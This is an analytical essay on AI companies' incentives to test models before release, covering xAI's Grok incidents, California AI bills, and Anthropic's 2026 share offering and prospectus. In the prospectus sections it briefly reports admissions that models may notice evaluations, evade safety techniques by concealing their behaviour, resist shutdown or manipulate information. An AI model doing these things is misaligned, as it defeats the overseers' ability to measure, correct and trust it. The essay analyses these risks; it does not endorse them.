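That was probably wrong. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, said at the time that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card with results for biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, and a description of its filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI most likely did some testing for dangerous abilities before the release and published nothing about it until people complained. Nobody outside the company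 can tell how thorough the testing was, or which of the results in the August card xAI already had on 9 July.

The best-known incident happened on 8 July, the day before Grok 4 launched, when the Grok account on the social network X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed instructions that staff had added to the account's software, including one not to fear offending people, and said they had been active for about 16 hours. A quick test of the changed instructions might have prevented the incident, but better tests of Grok 4 would not have, because the new model didn't cause it.

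Weak testing better explains what happened after the launch. Within days, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. They also found that it could answer "Hitler" when asked for its surname, apparently because it had found reports of the earlier scandal online. xAI changed the model's instructions. Users found the first problem by asking about politics, so a few hours of behavioural testing with web search switched on should have found it too.

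The most harmful episode came around the new year of 2026, when people used Grok on X to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The fault was in an image feature, not in the language model that xAI had released without a card. Foreseeing it did not require a sophisticated test, because xAI had been selling a "spicy" mode for sexual content since the previous summer. It is therefore more likely that xAI failed to act on the risk than that it failed to find it (P(acted on) rather than P(found) in the expected-value formula).

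xAI's record therefore doesn't show that skipping a system card causes accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long ones and had serious incidents as well. It does show what outsiders lose without a card: when something goes wrong, they can't tell whether the company missed the problem or knew about it and released the product anyway.

### What companies asked of lawmakers

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license powerful models and require tests before release. California's SB 1047, in 2024, was the first serious American attempt at such a law. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow a safety plan, hire independent auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill still left much unspecified. Bowen and colleagues note that it didn't explicitly require tests both with and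 without safeguards.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle these risks and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before harm occurred, and got some of them. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Musk supported the bill, although his company later released Grok 4 without a card. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

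In 2025 California passed a weaker law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The text that METR quotes requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, including how it sets and assesses its thresholds. When they release a new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved in them. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

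A third model is California's SB 813. As introduced in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That would reward testing without requiring it. It would also recreate part of the problem in Gujarat, because a developer that can choose its certifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one.

By late 2026 Amodei was asking for much more than SB 1047 had contained. Mathur reports that Amodei's November essay called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for regulators to have the power to block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

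His company's lobbying looked less bold. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. According to thezvi, it was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden a good deal of state law. Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, objected that it would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied at length, listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos. Those are fair points about the company's record, but they don't address Calvin's objection to the bill.

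OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year after Altman had asked for licensing, which closely fits the earlier prediction that a reputation-seeking company would welcome regulation in general but oppose particular rules. Anthropic fits the prediction only partly. It supported SB 53 and gave qualified support to SB 1047, but in 2024 it worked to limit the state's power to act early, and it apparently did something similar in 2026. There are good reasons to want one national law, and a hastily written power to block releases could do harm. Still, both companies have been most enthusiastic about powers to block releases when no particular bill was about to create them.

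### What a legal duty changes

A company that would lose money by delaying a release alone can gain from a law that makes its rivals delay too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for more testing would save its developer $100 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers. The delay would cost $300 million in sales if a rival kept going, but only $50 million if the rival had to wait too. The developer won't wait alone, but if a law makes both companies wait, each is $50 million better off than if neither had waited. So a company can drop a promise to pause alone and sincerely support a law that makes everyone pause, as Anthropic says it does. But a company that cares only about money would support that law too, so supporting it is weak evidence about a company's motives. Such a company might also expect the rules to burden smaller rivals more.

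Likewise, once the law requires the tests themselves, careless companies have to run them too, so running them is no longer evidence that a company is concerned about safety. Readers can then learn more from what a company does beyond the legal minimum and from whether it looks for problems it would rather not find.

Requiring developers to publish and follow their own policies can also backfire. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a promise in its published framework risks a fine, which gives it a reason to promise little. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons and meets the legal requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin complained that this document contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. A law that specified which dangers to test for, and who decides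 when the results are bad enough to stop, would leave developers less room to weaken their commitments.

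## Anthropic's share offering, 2026: what a reputation for safety is worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a company tests its models mainly for its reputation, that reputation must be worth something, and the sale gives some evidence of how much. Before an initial public offering (IPO), American law requires a company to give investors a prospectus describing its business and main risks. Anthropic's prospectus is part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Reuters reporters saw a draft in September, and some of the most quoted passages come from that draft.

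### What the threat of lawsuits does to a prospectus

People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the prospectus contains an important false statement or misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim up to the amount the shares fell below the offer price, although the company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If the discovery of a hidden problem pushed the shares $20 below that price, claims could reach $19.6 billion. No regulator vouches for the prospectus's accuracy, as Anthropic has to state on the cover, so investors rely heavily on the threat of these lawsuits.

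The warnings in the prospectus are the company's main protection against investor lawsuits. An investor who loses money because of a danger the prospectus clearly described will struggle to argue that the company hid it. A warning takes a lawyer a few hours to write and may defeat a claim worth billions, so a company has reason to list unlikely dangers as well as likely ones. But courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as a future possibility when it had already happened.

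Legal liability makes Anthropic's reassuring statements more credible than they would be in an advertisement, but adds much less credibility to its frightening ones. The law punishes companies for hiding dangers but hardly ever for exaggerating them, since exaggerated warnings seldom cause a buyer to overpay. The State of AI, an industry news site, is therefore only half right when it argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction until it had to repeat those warnings under legal liability.

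The same law applied to SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted about 38 pages of risks in the 277-page main body of SpaceX's prospectus and roughly 80 in the 261 pages of Anthropic's draft. So fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic may have seen more danger, or it may have had more cautious lawyers. The two companies are also hard to compare because SpaceX has a large rocket business.

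Other plaintiffs can use the same warnings against the company. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Warnings that help Anthropic show shareholders it hid nothing could also help these groups show that it knew of the danger. Alarming test results have the same drawback, so a company worried about lawsuits has some reason not to look for such results.

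### What Anthropic told investors about its tests

In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts creates a significant limitation" on its ability to judge whether a model is safe. It also warned that staff might discover some of a model's abilities only after it had been released and had caused a serious incident. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in the filed version that Anthropic might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". The risk of that expense gives even a purely commercial company a reason to test before release.

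Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes two further admissions in the filed version. Anthropic's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing what they are doing, so the company may become less able to measure how well they behave. Claude also increasingly does Anthropic's safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

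These admissions are reasons to think that P(found) in the expected-value formula is well below 1 and may be falling. Anthropic had already told safety specialists much the same in its August risk report, so it wasn't giving investors a rosier account of its tests. The admissions are good evidence that the company considers its tests fallible, but we can't infer much about its motives from them, because its lawyers would have wanted them in the prospectus anyway.

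Anthropic was vaguer about what safety costs. It called the work "resource-intensive" in the draft and said the returns were unclear, but it didn't say how much it spent. Wang and Soni cite the nearest available figure, which Anthropic had published earlier that month. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Testing before release is only part of that work, and the week may not have been typical.

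The draft is more specific about the pressure to release. Anthropic said that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It has also agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, according to The New Republic, and can't cancel most of it, even if longer testing delays a release.

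In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Anthropic's warning that AI "could" pose such a risk is mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, reported by Nolan, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Nolan was more struck by how unusual it is for a company to include the warning at all. Both are right, but investors are an obvious audience for warnings of doom if those warnings are a sales pitch, and a company that expected fear to raise its share price would presumably have made more of them.

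Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is to be expected of a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, but their risks do differ from the public's. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, which was about $1.5 trillion in total at the offer price. If an incident did $15 trillion of harm, they would bear at most a tenth of it. Even investors who take catastrophe seriously therefore have reason to want less testing than the public would.

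### Does danger sell the product?

Critics thought Anthropic was advertising Mythos Preview's power when it withheld the model. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology business, says that AI companies are unusual in calling their product world-changing and dangerous at once. In the dotcom boom, she told Reuters, companies going public could promise "big, safe growth". Her remark appears in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

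But some of the dangers Anthropic described to investors make poor advertising. It warned that its models might "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information", neither of which is likely to attract a bank choosing an assistant to handle its accounts.

Recent sales don't suggest that frightening people about AI is a powerful way to advertise it. Fable 5 came out in June, after two months of warnings about models of its class. In the next quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent on the quarter before. Mowshowitz considered this growth slow for the company and blamed it partly on users' dislike of several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and Fable's data rules. One quarter with so many possible causes can't settle the question, but the causes he named mostly concern the products' quality and convenience.

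### Winning cautious business customers

A reputation for safety could also attract businesses that fear leaked data or an assistant that deletes the wrong files. A manager who picks a supplier known for caution has a better excuse if something goes wrong. Anthropic told investors in the draft that it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Courts generally treat such a statement of belief as misleading only if the company doesn't hold the belief or hides facts that undercut it.

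Business customers account for 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year, according to a June research note by PitchBook (2026) analyst Harrison Rolfes. He estimated that existing customers were spending about 40 per cent more than a year earlier, even after subtracting those who had left or cut back. Trust in the company could explain these figures, but so could Claude's ability to write good code.

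Anthropic's description of how it wins these customers favours the second explanation. According to The New Republic, the company says in its filed prospectus that people who experience "Claude's value firsthand" recommend it at work, and that its use then spreads through the organisation. These people are recommending a useful product, though Anthropic's reputation for caution may help later, when the legal department has to approve the purchase.

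Surveys of business buyers could be misleading here, because few purchasing managers would tell an interviewer that safety doesn't matter. Their reactions to safety measures that inconvenience them are more revealing. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and the replies, for 30 days to look for cyberattacks. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic expected customers to dislike the policy and said it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

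Customers did dislike it. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that in August OpenAI announced an option to keep no data, and that within a month Anthropic had said it was working on an alternative. Anthropic began offering that alternative in November, days after the share sale. Business customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it themselves and hold the encryption keys. Software occasionally scans the data for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, which can't read the data. That should work well if a criminal has hijacked a customer's account, but less well if the customer is the attacker.

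For many of these customers, safety mostly means that nobody else can read their data. Anthropic was more worried about what someone might do with the model. Where these concerns conflicted, buyers wanted privacy, and Anthropic gave them most of what they asked for. Still, Anthropic expected to lose business when it adopted the rule in June, which is fairly good evidence that it was concerned about misuse. But the rule was a safeguard rather than a test, and customers who object to handing over their data might not object to longer testing.

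### Reassuring investors and attracting staff

Investors might pay more for shares in a careful company because it seems less likely to cause a disaster. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some would pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

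If there was a discount, the shares still sold well. Anthropic raised the price to $83 a share from a proposed range of $70 to $78. Demand exceeded $500 billion, about six times what was on offer, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. So a prospectus that mentions human extinction didn't frighten investors away. But the demand doesn't show that they were paying for safety, since SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June with far fewer pages of warnings. Both sets of buyers may have wanted a share of the AI boom.

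Outside shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic test less. An independent trust chooses most of the directors, and a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These rules protect testing from impatient investors, but the founders could still change their minds about it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) similarly notes that shareholders must trust the seven founders to do the right thing.

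The founders have large financial interests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the debut. All the founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but does not remove it.

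A reputation for safety probably does help with hiring. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation and had left by September. He said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Unlike customers, staff can often see whether managers act on test results, so a company can't keep a reputation for safety among its own researchers for long without partly deserving it. Easier hiring is therefore a more reliable reward for good testing than publicity is. How much Anthropic saves on salaries as a result, if anything, isn't public.

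### Do safety rules protect Anthropic from smaller rivals?

Regulation can protect a large company by imposing the same cost on companies of every size. If a testing law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026, but 40 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage.

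Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose essay on the dangers of AI had prompted the accusation, rejected it. Amodei said in a statement that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. This reasoning applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic does not need the business of start-ups that train competing models.

The terms of SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed, are a better defence. The law's heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue. The start-up in the example would be exempt, and for a company just above that threshold, $20 million would be at most 4 per cent of revenue.

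A more plausible target is any rival that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic has warned that these cheaper models could push prices down, according to the Straits Times. A law requiring lasting safeguards against misuse would be much harder for these rivals to comply with, because people who download a model can remove its filters. Anthropic would profit from such a law, but there is also a sound safety case for it, so we can infer very little from that profit about why Anthropic might support it.

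If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it did badly. The federal government stopped using its models in February and forced it to withdraw its best product in June. Sacks could reply that Anthropic tried and failed. But a company that cared only about profit would probably have become quieter after these setbacks, whereas in November Amodei asked for regulators to have the power to block training as well as releases.

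### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. If she is right, a company could gain from warning about extinction even if no customer or investor cared, because lawmakers would spend less time on issues such as how chatbots affect children.

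Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and the researchers then measured how much they worried about different risks. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

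People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that concern about catastrophe doesn't crowd out concern about present harm. People were also much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening headlines make the public forget about everyday problems. It is weaker evidence about lawmakers and companies, because a survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, while a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a testing team has limited staff. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had procedures for testing catastrophic abilities but no release test for flattery. That would be expected if catastrophic risks had taken up the testers' time, but OpenAI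 may just not have finished building the flattery test. A comparable experiment on a company's testing budget would be much more relevant here than another survey, but nobody has run one.

Anthropic did tell investors about present harms. The New Republic quotes its statement that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", and its warning that the risks may be greater for children. A company trying to keep attention on distant catastrophes could have worded this more gently, but again Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include it.

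### What Anthropic's positions have cost

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has wide leeway to decide for itself whether it is benefiting society. It quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's public purpose will come when pursuing it is expensive. Several of Anthropic's positions have already been expensive, but testing accounts for little of the known cost.

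| What Anthropic did | Was it testing? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refused some military uses of Claude | No, a limit on use | Loss of federal business; possible loss of other customers |
| Kept customers' data for 30 days | No, a safeguard | Complaints and perhaps slower sales |
| Released Fable 5 with safeguards that researchers then bypassed | Partly, because an outside test led to the government's order | 18 days without the product |
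| Moved the start of its next training run from November to January | No, a delay to allow more safety work | A later launch; no figure published |
| Carried out safety research, including tests | Partly | About 6 per cent of research computing in one week |

The most serious dispute was with the military. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

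Anthropic told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the case ends. Customers might delay buying Claude or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, so readers should be somewhat more willing to believe the company when it says it tests out of concern. But a company can hold firm views about autonomous weapons and still rush its tests.

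The June order that cut off Fable 5 is closer to a drawback of testing, because it followed the Amazon researchers' report. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected the government to step in once companies built something powerful enough to scare people. He thought the order might make OpenAI hesitate before its next release. Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could return (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

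By Kreps's standard, Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed. It lost federal business rather than change its terms for the military, but it softened the data rule after OpenAI offered customers something they preferred. Neither case shows what Anthropic would do if a test result threatened a launch worth billions.

On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced the delay to the next training run. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the company did more than he expected.

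The timing is also some evidence of how much Anthropic thinks its reputation is worth. If it had expected investors to pay more for shares in a cautious company, it would have had reason to announce the delay before selling them. Anthropic may not have decided on the delay by then, but it evidently didn't hurry the decision to help the sale.

### How the shares traded

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. On 24 November they fell 6.5 per cent to $81.91, their first close below the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Analysts blamed a wider fall in technology shares, the number of shares Anthropic had issued and doubts about spending on data centres. The Straits Times also cited competition from cheaper models. Mint mentioned public concern about AI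 safety, but did not present it as the main cause.

On that same day, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. One day's fall in Anthropic's shares can't show how investors felt about the story, because the fall had several possible causes. The shares fell further than the Nasdaq index, which lost 1.5 per cent, but they had also fallen on the previous two trading days, including one on which most of the market rose sharply.

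A reputation for safety could be worth a great deal without showing in these share prices. If it added 1 per cent to a company valued at $1.5 trillion, it would be worth $15 billion, but the shares moved by several times that much in a day. At that valuation, even a company that cares only about money may have a reason to test well, or to appear to. Researchers could learn more by comparing how rival companies' shares move when one of them delays a model or reports a serious fault. OpenAI would be the most useful comparison, but it doesn't plan to list before 2027.
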